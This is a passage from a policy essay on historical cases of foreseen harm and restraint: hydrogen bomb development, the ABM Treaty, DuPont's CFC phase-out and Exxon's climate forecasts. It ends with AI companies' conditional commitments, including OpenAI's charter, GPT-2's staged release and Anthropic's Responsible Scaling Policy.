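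The Soviet Union first tested a design like the American hydrogen bomb three years after the American test. People often put the gap at less than ten months, because the Soviet Union tested a bomb containing some fusion fuel on 12 August 1953. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990) disputes this because the 1953 device was a large fission bomb boosted by fusion.

### Would the Soviet Union have stopped?

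Historians could not study the Soviet side properly until after the Cold War. In *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, the historian David Holloway describes a 1996 conference in Dubna, Russia, with more than 100 papers, almost all by Russian historians or people who had worked on the Soviet programme.

Soviet work on the hydrogen bomb began before Truman's announcement. The physicist Andrei Sakharov joined it in 1948 and that year proposed the design that his country tested in 1953. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Hydrogen Bomb Program* (2014), the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949 prompted the government to make the hydrogen bomb a high priority. Soviet leaders also knew about American research from Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who spied for them. But Physics Today's *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* calls the bomb "an uninvented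 technology" at the time of Truman's announcement, because neither country had a working design.

We can't tell from these dates what Stalin would have done if Truman had renounced the bomb or offered a mutual ban. According to a short review in Amok Dispatch, Holloway doubts in *Stalin and the Bomb* that Stalin would have reciprocated, given his "malevolent and suspicious personality". Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and Lavrenty Beria, who oversaw the nuclear programme, would have taken American restraint for a trick or a weakness. Both men were judging a choice Stalin never faced, though Sakharov was an insider. Soviet work would probably have continued, at least until Stalin died in March 1953.

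So the majority's hope of leading by example was probably mistaken. Their argument that the United States could do without the bomb is stronger, and York judged the committee's advice basically correct. The first US test came 33 months after Truman's decision. If the United States had waited for the Soviet test of August 1953 and then taken another 33 months, it would have tested a hydrogen device in May 1956, about six months after the Soviet Union tested a comparable one. In the meantime it would have had many more atomic bombs than the Soviet Union. An atomic bomb it tested in November 1952 had the force of about 500,000 tons of TNT, somewhat more than the Soviet bomb of 1953.

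This estimate is rough. American scientists found a workable design only in 1951, and a slower programme might have taken longer to find it. American leaders in 1950 also could not have known how close the Soviet Union was. Still, restraint by one country looks less reckless if that country can detect when a rival has gone ahead and can withstand being second for a while.

### How a defence can add to the danger

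By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy much of the other, and both relied on the threat of retaliation to prevent an attack. An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system uses radar to find incoming warheads and interceptor missiles to destroy them. A country that could block retaliation might feel free to attack first, so its enemy has a reason to build more missiles, even though the ABM system itself kills nobody.

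Suppose a country believes it must be able to land 100 warheads on its enemy to deter an attack. The enemy then builds 100 interceptors, each with a 50% chance of destroying one warhead. The table shows what could happen in this invented example.

| Situation | Warheads launched | Warheads stopped | Warheads that land |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the defence | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| The country doesn't respond | 100 | 50 | 50 |
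| It adds just enough warheads to restore its threat | 150 | 50 | 100 |
| It adds enough in case every interceptor works | 200 | 50 | 150 |

In the last row, the defended country has paid for 100 interceptors and would suffer 50 more explosions than before. Cautious planners would tend towards that row, because nobody can be sure how well interceptors work until a war. The response can also be cheap, because by 1970 engineers could put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRV).

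Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, used this reasoning in private against a $10 billion missile defence. He estimated that if the Soviet Union did not react to it and the United States struck first, 70 million people would die in the Soviet Union and only 15 million in the United States. He argued that Soviet leaders could not accept that and would add weapons until their retaliation could again kill about 80 million Americans. The United States would then have to expand both its defence and its attacking force, beginning two decades of escalation.

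McNamara made the argument publicly in San Francisco on 18 September 1967. He said a heavy American defence would strongly motivate the Soviet Union to enlarge its attacking force enough to cancel the advantage. He called this the "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon", according to the University of Toronto's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*. He also argued that the existing American force was a sufficient deterrent. In his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*, McNamara (1967) said the United States had more than 2,200 weapons on alert, and that 400 of them could destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry.

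Yet McNamara used the same speech to announce a "thin" ABM system. Walt Rostow had described the plan to President Johnson in August, in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant* (Rostow, 1967), as a system directed mainly at China that would also give American missiles some protection from a Soviet attack. Morton Halperin found the speech puzzling, and in *The Decision to Deploy the ABM* he looked for an explanation in bureaucratic and domestic politics. Others thought the system would be useful in negotiations. Time's *The Missing Card* quoted Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader, who hoped it would lead to talks and avert an arms race costing each country $40 billion. McNamara had foreseen the harm and explained it well, but he still approved a step towards it.

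### From Kosygin's objection to a treaty

Soviet leaders at first rejected the American argument. In London in February 1967, the premier, Alexei Kosygin, told British ministers that it was "obscurantism and misanthropy". He asked what kind of philosophy was concerned with "killing people in the cheapest possible way", according to American notes on the talks (State Department, *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs*, 1967). If all countries perfected their defences, he said, they could live in peace.

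He accepted more of the argument than these remarks suggest. In the same conversation he said he fully understood that one side's defences led the other to develop new offensive weapons, and that ABM systems were very costly. His main objection was that governments would spend the money saved by not building ABM systems on offensive weapons. He told reporters in London that defensive systems did not cause arms races. *Russians Agree to Missile Talks* (Anderson, 1967) reported that six days later the Communist Party newspaper Pravda presented his remarks as an offer to discuss both offensive and defensive weapons.

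Kosygin took the same position when he met Johnson and McNamara at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June. He wanted any talks to cover offensive as well as defensive weapons, and he doubted that much was possible while the Vietnam War continued. Johnson assured him that the Americans wanted to discuss both kinds of weapons. Benjamin Read, a State Department official, summarised the discussions in *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*.

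*NAC ABM Briefing* (1967) recalls that the Soviet Union, too, had provoked its rival and ended up relatively worse off, because American fears of a Soviet lead in missiles, the so-called missile gap, had led to an American build-up. The briefing suggests that this might have made Soviet leaders receptive to McNamara's argument, but notes that they went on exaggerating their technical progress.

By the time formal talks began in Helsinki in November 1969, the Soviet position had changed. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001), a collection of declassified documents, shows the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, worrying that ABM systems were destabilising. In 1970, American intelligence analysts observed that the Soviet Union had greatly reduced its plans for defending Moscow. They thought it had probably realised that an attacker could overwhelm the system.

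President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger were at first reluctant to limit missile defence. In 1969 they proposed Safeguard, an ABM system with 12 sites. The Senate tied on funding it, and the vice-president cast the deciding vote in favour. Kissinger advised Nixon that an outright ABM ban was probably not in America's interest, because it would improve the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate after an American first strike. Both men also saw Safeguard as a bargaining chip. In April 1970 the Americans proposed that each side defend only its capital, possibly expecting a refusal, but the Soviet delegation showed interest. A year later the Americans asked for four sites to the Soviet Union's one, which the Soviet negotiators thought absurd.

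The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in May 1972. It allowed each country one site to defend its capital and one to defend a field of missiles, with up to 100 interceptors at each site. It banned nationwide defences and systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers, and it restricted radars. In 1974, Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev cut the limit to one site and 100 interceptors per country. The Soviet Union kept its defence of Moscow. The United States kept its site near Grand Forks, North Dakota, but Congress soon closed it.

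Each country used its own satellites and other equipment to check that the other was complying, and promised not to interfere with the other's equipment. A joint commission dealt with disputes. A national missile defence would have needed large radars and many launchers, which are hard to hide and take years to build, so a country that caught its rival cheating would have had time to respond. Satellites would be less useful for checking limits on AI, the subject of current US–China talks, because they can photograph a data centre but not the model inside it.

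By then Kissinger had adopted McNamara's argument. In June 1972 he told members of Congress that limiting defences reduced the incentive to keep deploying offensive weapons. Events over the next decade did not support his claim very well. A companion agreement limited missile launchers but not warheads, and both countries fitted many of their missiles with several warheads each.

The National Institute for Public Policy's *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (2021) argues that the arms race does not fit McNamara's account. The growth in warheads after 1972 supports this criticism, but some reactions were real. In the mid-1960s the United States accelerated its Poseidon submarine missile partly as a hedge against a full-scale Soviet missile defence that did not yet exist. It then deployed Poseidon with multiple warheads and kept it after the treaty had ruled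 out that defence. An arms race that starts for the reason McNamara gave can evidently continue after that reason is gone.

### The American withdrawal

Opposition to the treaty grew when President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan that included defences in space. In the 1980s his administration reinterpreted the treaty to permit more of this work, and the Clinton administration later restored the narrower reading. President George W. Bush wanted to end the restrictions. He gave the required six months' notice in December 2001, and the United States withdrew in June 2002.

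Burr recorded the main arguments shortly before Bush gave notice. Bush and his advisers called the treaty a relic of the Cold War that interfered with defence against new threats, especially future long-range missiles from North Korea and Iraq. It also blocked tests they wanted to conduct. President Vladimir Putin doubted those threats were serious and thought the treaty promoted stability. Russian officials worried that an American defence could eventually weaken their own deterrent. The United States could answer that a system able to stop a few missiles would do little against Russia's thousands of warheads, but leaving the treaty would also free the country to build a larger system.

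Later events partly supported both sides. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia declared itself no longer bound by START II, a treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. In 2018 Putin unveiled weapons designed to evade missile defences and blamed the American withdrawal for them. But in May 2002, while the withdrawal was under way, the two countries had agreed to cut their deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 each. Over the next fifteen years the United States installed only 44 long-range interceptors, fewer than the ABM Treaty had allowed. There was no immediate race in warheads, perhaps because the defence stayed small.

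### Did the defences simply not work?

By 1972 both governments believed that large missile defences would provoke more offensive weapons. Each could see what the other was building, and the defences would be enormously expensive, with uncertain benefit. In 1950, by contrast, the Americans expected a hydrogen bomb to work, and they could hope to detect a rival's bomb only when it was tested, by which time the rival would already have the weapon. They also greatly feared being left behind. A country without missile defences had less to fear, because it could answer a rival's defences by adding warheads. The committee had claimed in 1949 that atomic bombs would be an equally good answer to a rival's hydrogen bomb, but Truman was unwilling to rely on them.

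A simpler explanation is that the two countries gave up a defence that didn't work. White House staff estimated in January 1971 that, against the worst attack they foresaw for 1979, a four-site Safeguard system would save only about ten more of 1,000 US missiles than no defence would. That August, Kissinger admitted in private that he had "no military rationale for the missile sites". On this view, the two governments would have stopped building missile defences to save money, even without a treaty.

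That probably explains why Congress was so willing to accept low limits, but it doesn't explain everything in the treaty. Negotiators spent much of the summer of 1971 arguing about lasers and other weapons that nobody had yet built. The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed limits on them, which suggests they thought such systems might one day be useful. Arms control officials supported limits to prevent a future race, and so did David Packard, the deputy defence secretary. Nixon told the delegation to seek a ban on space-based, sea-based, air-based and mobile systems, while leaving room for research on fixed land-based lasers. Both countries also gave up a nationwide defence against China, whose small force would have been easier to stop than a superpower's.

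The two explanations also overlap. The defences looked ineffective partly because the other side could add warheads to overwhelm them, as McNamara argued. A small arsenal can't overwhelm a defence as easily, so his argument had less force once American leaders were thinking mainly about North Korea and Iraq. The United States then left the treaty, even though satellites could still verify compliance and Russia wanted to keep it.

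## Companies that foresaw harm: chlorofluorocarbons and oil

The superpowers limited missile defences partly because each expected to suffer from the arms race that would follow. A company whose product damages the atmosphere has less reason to hold back, because it keeps the profit but suffers only part of the damage. Still, in 1975 the American chemical company DuPont promised to stop making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) if credible evidence showed that they endangered health by destroying ozone. It decided to stop almost thirteen years later. Scientists at the oil company Exxon began reporting forecasts of global warming in 1977, most of which were accurate. Exxon went on selling oil and told the public that the science was too uncertain to act on.

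### The 1974 prediction

CFCs came onto the market in the 1930s as a safer alternative to ammonia and other dangerous refrigerants, DuPont told Congress in 2007. Manufacturers later put them in spray cans, which became their largest use. According to Resources' *Aerosol Sprays*, worldwide use grew by about 10% a year up to 1974, enough to double in just over seven years.

That year Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, predicted that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. Science News' *Freon*, named after DuPont's brand of CFCs, described how. The gases drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from a molecule of ozone, leaving ordinary oxygen. It then loses that oxygen atom and can react with more ozone, so Rowland expected each chlorine atom to destroy thousands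 of ozone molecules. If production continued, the concentration of CFCs could reach 10 to 30 times its 1974 level.

Ozone blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light, so losing it would mean more skin cancer and perhaps damage to crops and marine life. Laboratory experiments supported the chemistry, but the rest was a forecast, and nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone.

### DuPont's promise

DuPont was the world's largest producer of CFCs. In 1974 its vice-president Raymond McCarthy told Congress that the theory that CFCs deplete ozone was "purely speculative" (Multinational Monitor, 1990). The next year the company bought full-page newspaper advertisements to defend its product. In one of them, in the New York Times on 30 June 1975, DuPont promised that it was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" if "reputable evidence" showed that some CFCs caused a health hazard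 by depleting ozone. *Du Pont*, a critical paper by the campaign group Greenpeace, reproduces the wording and quotes DuPont's chairman in a trade magazine dated 16 July, calling the theory "a science fiction tale".

Outside experts took the theory more seriously. A federal task force concluded in 1975 that CFC releases were "a legitimate cause for concern". *Synthetics, Latent Risks and Governmental Response*, a legal analysis from the time, reported that the task force suggested ending all uses that released the two main CFCs into the air, but left about two and a half years in which the case for a ban might still change. A year-long study by the National Research Council (NRC) then confirmed the mechanism. Time's *Ozone Alert* reported the NRC's estimate that releases at the 1973 rate could eventually deplete the ozone layer by as much as 7%. Health authorities expected this to cause about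 200 more cases of malignant melanoma a year in the United States, on top of the existing 8,400, and more cases of other skin cancers.

The NRC's scientists thought that some or most CFC sprays would eventually have to be eliminated, but they advised a short delay because, as *Resources* explained, better atmospheric measurements were likely to improve the estimates within two years. DuPont was therefore not alone in wanting more research in 1976, though it was more dismissive of the existing research.

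After the bad publicity, consumers cut back before regulators acted. Worldwide use of CFCs fell by about 15% between 1974 and 1975, with the entire drop in the United States. According to the Environmental Protection Agency's *Statement at a Public Meeting on Chlorofluorocarbons*, the agency required warning labels from April 1977 on pesticide sprays that contained CFCs and began considering other nonessential uses. American agencies went on to phase out CFC propellants, and some other countries took weaker steps. World production stayed below its 1974 peak until 1983. DuPont kept making CFCs for refrigerators and other uses, and in 1979 it was still pointing out that nobody had detected any loss of ozone.

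### From waiting to supporting limits

DuPont changed its position on further CFC regulation in September 1986. It said in a published statement that it had opposed regulation because any ozone loss would be gradual and researchers seemed likely to settle the question fairly soon, so there appeared to be time to find out without harming anyone. It now believed that the main uncertainties could take decades to resolve. Meanwhile, CFC production had climbed back to its mid-1970s level.

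DuPont still saw no immediate danger. It cited measurements showing no persistent change in total global ozone over twenty years, and computer models predicting no significant change for several decades. But all the models predicted serious depletion if emissions grew to three to five times their level at the time. At the pre-1974 growth rate, emissions would have reached that level in only 12 to 17 years. DuPont therefore saw further growth as the source of harm and concluded that it would be "prudent to limit" worldwide emissions under a new United Nations agreement.

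DuPont used scientific uncertainty as a reason to wait in the 1970s and as a reason for limits in 1986. The later argument was better, since waiting is safe only if the answer arrives before the damage. But DuPont could have made it earlier, once the two years that the NRC's scientists had in mind had passed without settling the question.

DuPont also interpreted the evidence in its own favor. Its statement left out the large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica that British scientists had reported in 1985. The editor of the journal that printed the statement added a footnote referring readers to a comment by Rowland and a statement from the US National Ozone Expedition.

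Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required industrial countries to halve their CFC production and consumption over roughly a decade, gave developing countries longer, and restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join. On 24 March 1988, DuPont called for a total phase-out. New findings about the extent of global ozone loss had convinced the company that a 50% cut was not enough, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* (1988).

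The company aimed for an "orderly transition", which in practice meant years of further production. In January 1990 it testified that bringing the phase-out forward to July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects industry predictions about regulation. Governments later chose an even earlier date. As of September 1995, the United States was due to end production that December under a treaty amendment, although two Republican congressmen had introduced bills to slow or cancel the phase-out (AIP, 1995).

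### Why DuPont changed course

DuPont says it followed the science, and its March 1988 decision did come straight after the new findings. Smith (1998), in *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995*, rules out the explanation that new managers brought new values. Management was consistent through the first three phases of the strategy, so something outside the company probably prompted the change.

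Evidence of ozone loss can't explain DuPont's move in 1986, because the company said then that there was no persistent loss. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that DuPont was pursuing its economic interests, under pressure from the political impact of the ozone hole and the threat of regulation at home. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and international rules offered DuPont and a few other producers new, more profitable markets for replacements.

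DuPont's 1986 statement is consistent with this. The company had started looking for alternatives in the mid-1970s and published a list of promising ones in 1980. It complained that neither customers nor regulators had given it enough incentive to sell the alternatives, and estimated that with the right incentives it could introduce them in volume in about five years.

To illustrate the incentive problem with invented numbers, suppose a kilogram of CFC costs the customer $1 and earns its maker 10 cents, while a substitute costs $3 and earns its maker 50 cents. Customers won't pay $3 while anyone still sells the CFC, so a company that stops alone loses its 10 cents. If every producer has to stop, the company earns 40 cents more on each kilogram, provided customers still need the product. The CFC patents had expired in the 1940s, whereas new chemicals needed safety tests and new factories,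 which large companies could best afford.

Regulation and profit therefore worked together. A ban in the United States alone would have let foreign rivals sell CFCs elsewhere, and DuPont insisted in 1986 that "only cooperative action among countries will be effective". The company had a commercial reason to say so, but it was also right, because CFCs do the same damage wherever they are released.

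Liability probably mattered less. Someone with skin cancer could hardly prove which company's gas had caused it, or that ozone loss had caused it at all. Continuing to sell CFCs after publicly accepting the evidence might have increased the legal risk, but the reasons DuPont gave publicly were the science and the need for common rules.

DuPont stopped making chlorofluorocarbons partly because it expected to make more money from substitutes, which makes the case weaker evidence that foreseen harm restrains companies. But the substitutes became valuable only because the public and governments had come to believe Molina and Rowland's warning, so the warning influenced DuPont through its customers and regulators.

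DuPont helped to bring about international limits, but the treaty was not its creation. Falkner (2005) considers whether corporations gained a "pervasive, even hegemonic" influence over ozone policy. DuPont objected to the 1996 deadline but could not stop governments from tightening the limits, which suggests that corporations did not control the policy.

### What Exxon's scientists projected

The US oil industry's main trade association knew by the 1950s that burning fossil fuels might warm the planet. Exxon's knowledge is easier to assess because its scientists recorded numerical forecasts. (Exxon became ExxonMobil when it merged with Mobil in 1999.) In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes collected 32 internal documents from 1977 to 2002 and 72 peer-reviewed publications from 1982 to 2014. They searched these for forecasts that gave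 both future temperatures and the atmospheric changes that would cause them.

Seven internal memos and five scientific papers qualified. They contained 16 temperature projections. The company's scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of them, usually with academic colleagues, and had taken the other four from outside sources.

Supran and colleagues checked each projection against what happened between its publication and 2019, or the last year it covered. First they compared the predicted and actual warming per decade. They counted a projection as accurate if statistical uncertainty, measured with a 95% confidence interval, could explain the difference.

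This comparison can penalise a good climate model for someone's bad guess about future emissions. The second test therefore compares warming with radiative forcing, the extra energy trapped by greenhouse gases, in watts per square metre:

*Warming per doubling of CO₂ = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)*

The number 3.7 is the forcing, in watts per square metre, from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Where a document gave only carbon dioxide concentrations, Supran and colleagues calculated the forcing as 5.35 times the natural logarithm of the new concentration divided by the old one. For example, a rise from 340 to 410 parts per million adds about 1 watt per square metre. A model that predicted 0.6°C of warming from that rise would imply about 2.2°C for a doubling.

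Some documents gave several projections for different levels of emissions, so the results depend slightly on what counts as one forecast.

| Test | Accurate projections | Accurate sets, counting each graph or table once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warming per decade | 10 of 16 (63%) | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| Warming relative to forcing | 12 of 16 (75%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |

A projection with wide error bars passes these tests more easily than a precise one. Supran and colleagues therefore calculated a skill score, which compares a projection's error with the error from assuming no warming at all. If the no-warming forecast is off by 0.5°C and the projection by 0.1°C, the score is 80%. The 16 projections averaged 67% on both tests, and the company's own models averaged 72% and 75%. Eighteen academic and government projections from 1970 to 2007 averaged 69%. On average, the company's scientists predicted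 0.20°C of warming per decade, almost the same as the 0.19°C in the academic and government projections.

The scientists also correctly rejected the idea of a coming ice age. In documents from 1979 to 1985, their typical estimate was that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, give or take five years, and the UN's climate panel announced its detection in 1995. Their estimates of how much carbon people could emit from 2015 to 2100 while keeping warming below 2°C ranged from 251 to 716 billion tonnes. Recent calculations put it at 442 to 651 billion.

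Seven of the 16 projections came from a single model in 1985, so these are not 16 independent results. Two of the three researchers had given expert advice in lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns for investors to sell their shares in them. Their conclusions about the company's motives therefore deserve more caution, but anyone can check the arithmetic, and the projections' agreement with academic forecasts is hard to dismiss. The study is better evidence of foresight than of secrecy, since anyone could read the five published papers.

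### What Exxon said in public

Exxon's managers had access to these forecasts. A company scientist, James Black, briefed its management committee on global warming in 1977, and a 1982 briefing with a temperature projection circulated widely among managers. Exxon marked that briefing as proprietary. Executives had therefore been warned, although some may not have believed the scientists.

In public, the company stressed doubt. An internal memo from 1988 set out a strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. Lee Raymond, then chief executive, said in 1999 that climate projections were based on unproven models or "sheer speculation". His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that the models weren't good enough to show how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, though Exxon's 1982 projection implied a difference of 1.3°C. Supran and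 colleagues also found that the company's scientists reported about as much uncertainty as academics did, and never suggested that human-caused warming might not happen.

ExxonMobil responded to the study by saying that its understanding of climate science had "developed along with that of the broader scientific community", according to the news report *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s*. This is consistent with the study's finding that the company knew about as much as outside scientists did, but it does not explain why executives described the science so differently from their own researchers.

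Some internal work predicted that some effects of warming would benefit offshore drilling in the Arctic. Truthout's *New Documents Expose Exxon's Attempt to Suppress Damning Climate Evidence*, an opinion article hostile to the company, describes a 1992 paper on drilling in the Beaufort Sea, north of Alaska and Canada. The paper predicted that with less ice, "offshore petroleum operations will become easier and less costly".

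### The lawsuits in 2026

Nine states and dozens of local governments have sued energy companies over the costs of climate change, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Review of Boulder Case Could Shape the Future*. If the governments won, the companies would have to pay for some of the harm that now falls on others. This would bring the point where they choose to stop closer to the point that is best for society.

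A lawsuit filed in 2018 may decide whether this can happen. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, accused Exxon and the Canadian company Suncor of misleading the public about climate change while selling fossil fuels without limit. The companies deny wrongdoing, according to Reuters' *US Supreme Court to hear Exxon and Suncor bid* (2026). Colorado's supreme court let the suit proceed in 2025, and the US Supreme Court heard the companies' appeal on 5 October 2026.

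The companies argued that federal law governs pollution that crosses state borders, and that local juries should not make national energy policy. The Trump administration supported them. Boulder's lawyer replied that states have always provided remedies for injuries within their borders. He said that under the deception claim, the companies could keep producing as much fuel as properly informed customers would buy. Even a victory on that claim would punish misleading statements without directly limiting production. CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit* noted that one justice had withdrawn from the case, and that a tie would let Boulder's suit continue. The court should rule by summer 2027.

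Other courts have reached different results. On 8 October a New York appeals court upheld the dismissal of New York City's consumer-protection suit against ExxonMobil, Shell and BP, according to *Enviro Marketing Lessons From NY Greenwashing Ruling* (Bahn, Solorzano and Poncia, 2026). In Washington state, two tribes won permission to pursue their claims. As of 19 November, the companies were trying to appeal that decision and the Supreme Court had not yet ruled, according to *Oil Giants Fight For Quick Appeal Of Tribal Climate Suit Order* (Riley, 2026). Massachusetts is pursuing its own case and has filed previously undisclosed documents about ExxonMobil's internal deliberations, according to *New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil* (Kusnetz, 2026).

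### Why similar foresight led to different conduct

Better forecasts do not explain why DuPont eventually stopped and Exxon didn't. If anything, Exxon's scientists made more accurate forecasts. Most of their projections have held up, whereas DuPont still wrongly believed in 1986 that then-current emissions were safe.

Ozone loss and global warming affect the whole world, including people who never bought the products, so neither company bore most of the harm. But customers worried about skin cancer could give up spray cans more easily than drivers worried about the climate could give up gasoline, which they needed to get to work. Many Americans gave up spray cans in 1975, so DuPont lost sales long before it accepted the science.

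The lack of a replacement product made restraint much harder for Exxon. DuPont could sell another refrigerant to the same customers. ExxonMobil spent years promoting fuel made from algae, but Joseph Weissman, a scientist who had worked on the programme, called it a "dead end" when Massachusetts questioned him under oath. Wind and solar power can replace much fossil fuel, but an oil company has no special advantage in producing either and would start again against new competitors.

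CFCs were also a small part of DuPont's business. The official who signed its 1986 statement ran the Freon division, which was within a department that also made pigments. Exxon's business was nearly all oil and gas, and its own calculations implied that keeping warming below 2°C would limit how much of them people could burn. Managers who acted fully on that conclusion would have had to plan for a smaller company.

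Competition added to the problem, because rivals would probably have replaced much of the oil if Exxon had cut production alone. The Montreal Protocol largely removed this risk for CFC producers by imposing cuts on their main competitors too. No climate treaty has set comparable limits on oil production.

Two companies are too few to measure how much each difference mattered, especially since nearly all the differences favoured restraint at DuPont. The later history of the Montreal Protocol suggests that substitutes were important, because common rules are easier to adopt when the people who must follow them have something else to use or sell. Governments had more trouble using the treaty to phase out methyl bromide, a pesticide that also destroys ozone, because some farmers argued that they had no adequate replacement.

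### Who decides whether the condition is met?

DuPont's promise had the same form as the AI companies' conditional commitments, and it depended on DuPont's interpretation. The company did not specify who counted as reputable, how strong the evidence had to be, or whether a forecast of harm was enough. By 1979 it was emphasising that nobody had detected ozone loss. No forecast, however good, could meet that standard, so a promise that had appeared to be based on foresight now committed DuPont to act only after the damage was detected. CFCs last for decades in the atmosphere, so by the time anyone could measure the damage, the CFCs already released would cause more.

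DuPont could have honestly considered the evidence against chlorofluorocarbons too weak. Suppose that stopping would cost a company $100 million, and that continuing would do $10 billion of harm if a theory is true. If everyone's losses count, the company should stop once the theory is more than 1% likely. But if the company would bear only 1% of the harm, continuing could cost it at most $100 million, so it would have no financial reason to stop even if the theory were certain. Its managers can sincerely feel that the evidence is still too weak because they are weighing it against the company's own costs.

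An outside judge would have helped, though perhaps less than one might expect. If DuPont had agreed to follow the NRC, it would not have had to stop production immediately after the 1976 report, because the NRC's scientists advised a short delay. But DuPont would then have faced another decision at a known time, much as the biologists who paused their experiments in 1974 knew that a meeting would review the pause within months. Instead, DuPont could keep waiting for better evidence without ever having to say that its promise had lapsed. The advertisement also included no penalty for breaking the promise. Production ended on a fixed date only after governments had set one, and their date was earlier than the one DuPont had told Congress would be too soon.

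## AI companies' written promises to stop, 2018–2026

DuPont's promise to stop making CFCs was one sentence in an advertisement, and it left DuPont to judge the evidence. AI companies have written much longer promises, some with tests, thresholds and named decision-makers. The companies have revised these promises several times, and the biggest changes concern what a company will do if its rivals don't stop.

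### Stepping aside for a safer rival

OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory, published its charter in 2018. It was worried that the last stage of building AGI would become a race that left too little time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but it gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

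In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team that doesn't mind who wins has no reason to cut safety. OpenAI promised to be that kind of team, but only towards a rival it approved of. The clause didn't cover a race against a company OpenAI distrusted, or danger from its own models when it was ahead. In the same document, OpenAI wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence.

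OpenAI is not known to have ever invoked the clause. Euronews (2026) reported that the new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 no longer included the promise. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that month that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that makes people do crazy things, and that the only solution was to share the technology so widely that nobody has the ring. Unlike the clause, this remedy for a race doesn't require anyone to stop.

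### What happened with GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights that could continue a short prompt for several fairly coherent paragraphs. The company withheld the full model, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", such as writing misleading news stories, impersonating others online and automating spam and abuse. It released a version less than a tenth of the size, followed by larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

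By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but its research partners had found that many readers thought GPT-2's text credible and that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. In August, while OpenAI was still withholding the full model, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing.

Some researchers had accused OpenAI from the start of exaggerating the danger for publicity, and the uneventful release seemed to prove them right. Sceptics have since cited GPT-2 whenever a company calls a model too dangerous to release. They have a point about GPT-2 itself, because the Brown copy was available for months without OpenAI's precautions and no wave of abuse followed. But people did later use more capable models for spam and propaganda, so OpenAI's forecast had some basis, even though it was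 early.

OpenAI also withheld the release of GPT-2 but did not limit scaling. By 2020 it had trained GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large.

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, OpenAI said it thought the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree "to limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models". It wanted public standards for when to stop a training run, and expected that developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down "at critical junctures". These were opinions about what all developers should do, and OpenAI didn't say what would show that such steps were needed. Its clearest statement about its own conduct was that it would change its plans for releasing models if the harms began to outweigh the benefits.

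### How a conditional commitment works

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In September 2023 it published the first Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2023) called a "public commitment to a concrete framework" for managing catastrophic risks. By these it meant disasters on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which an AI model had directly caused and which would not have happened without it. The commitment had four steps:

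1. Anthropic tests its models for dangerous abilities at set intervals.
2. It compares the results with a capability threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* put a model at AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or textbook, or showed some ability to act on its own.
3. Each level requires a set of safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights.
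4. If the safeguards aren't ready, training has to wait. As Anthropic put it, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

The policy included a safety margin so that the tests would give a warning before a model became dangerous. Anthropic measured the margin in effective compute, which multiplies the amount of computation by the efficiency of the training method, so tripling both gives nine times the effective compute. Anthropic would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, or every three months, and the tests were supposed to give a warning when a model was at one-sixth of the dangerous level. For example, if models become dangerous at 600 units, the warning should come at 100. A model that just passes at 99 would be tested again at 396 at the latest, and that test would give the warning before the model reached 600.

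A fixed safety margin only works if someone can tell how far away a dangerous ability is. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its techniques couldn't give "confident buffer predictions" and stopped requiring the margin, according to its online record of changes (Anthropic, 2026). It also reported minor lapses, such as finishing one round of tests three days late. Dropping the margin mattered more, because Anthropic might then discover a dangerous ability only after training the model that had it.

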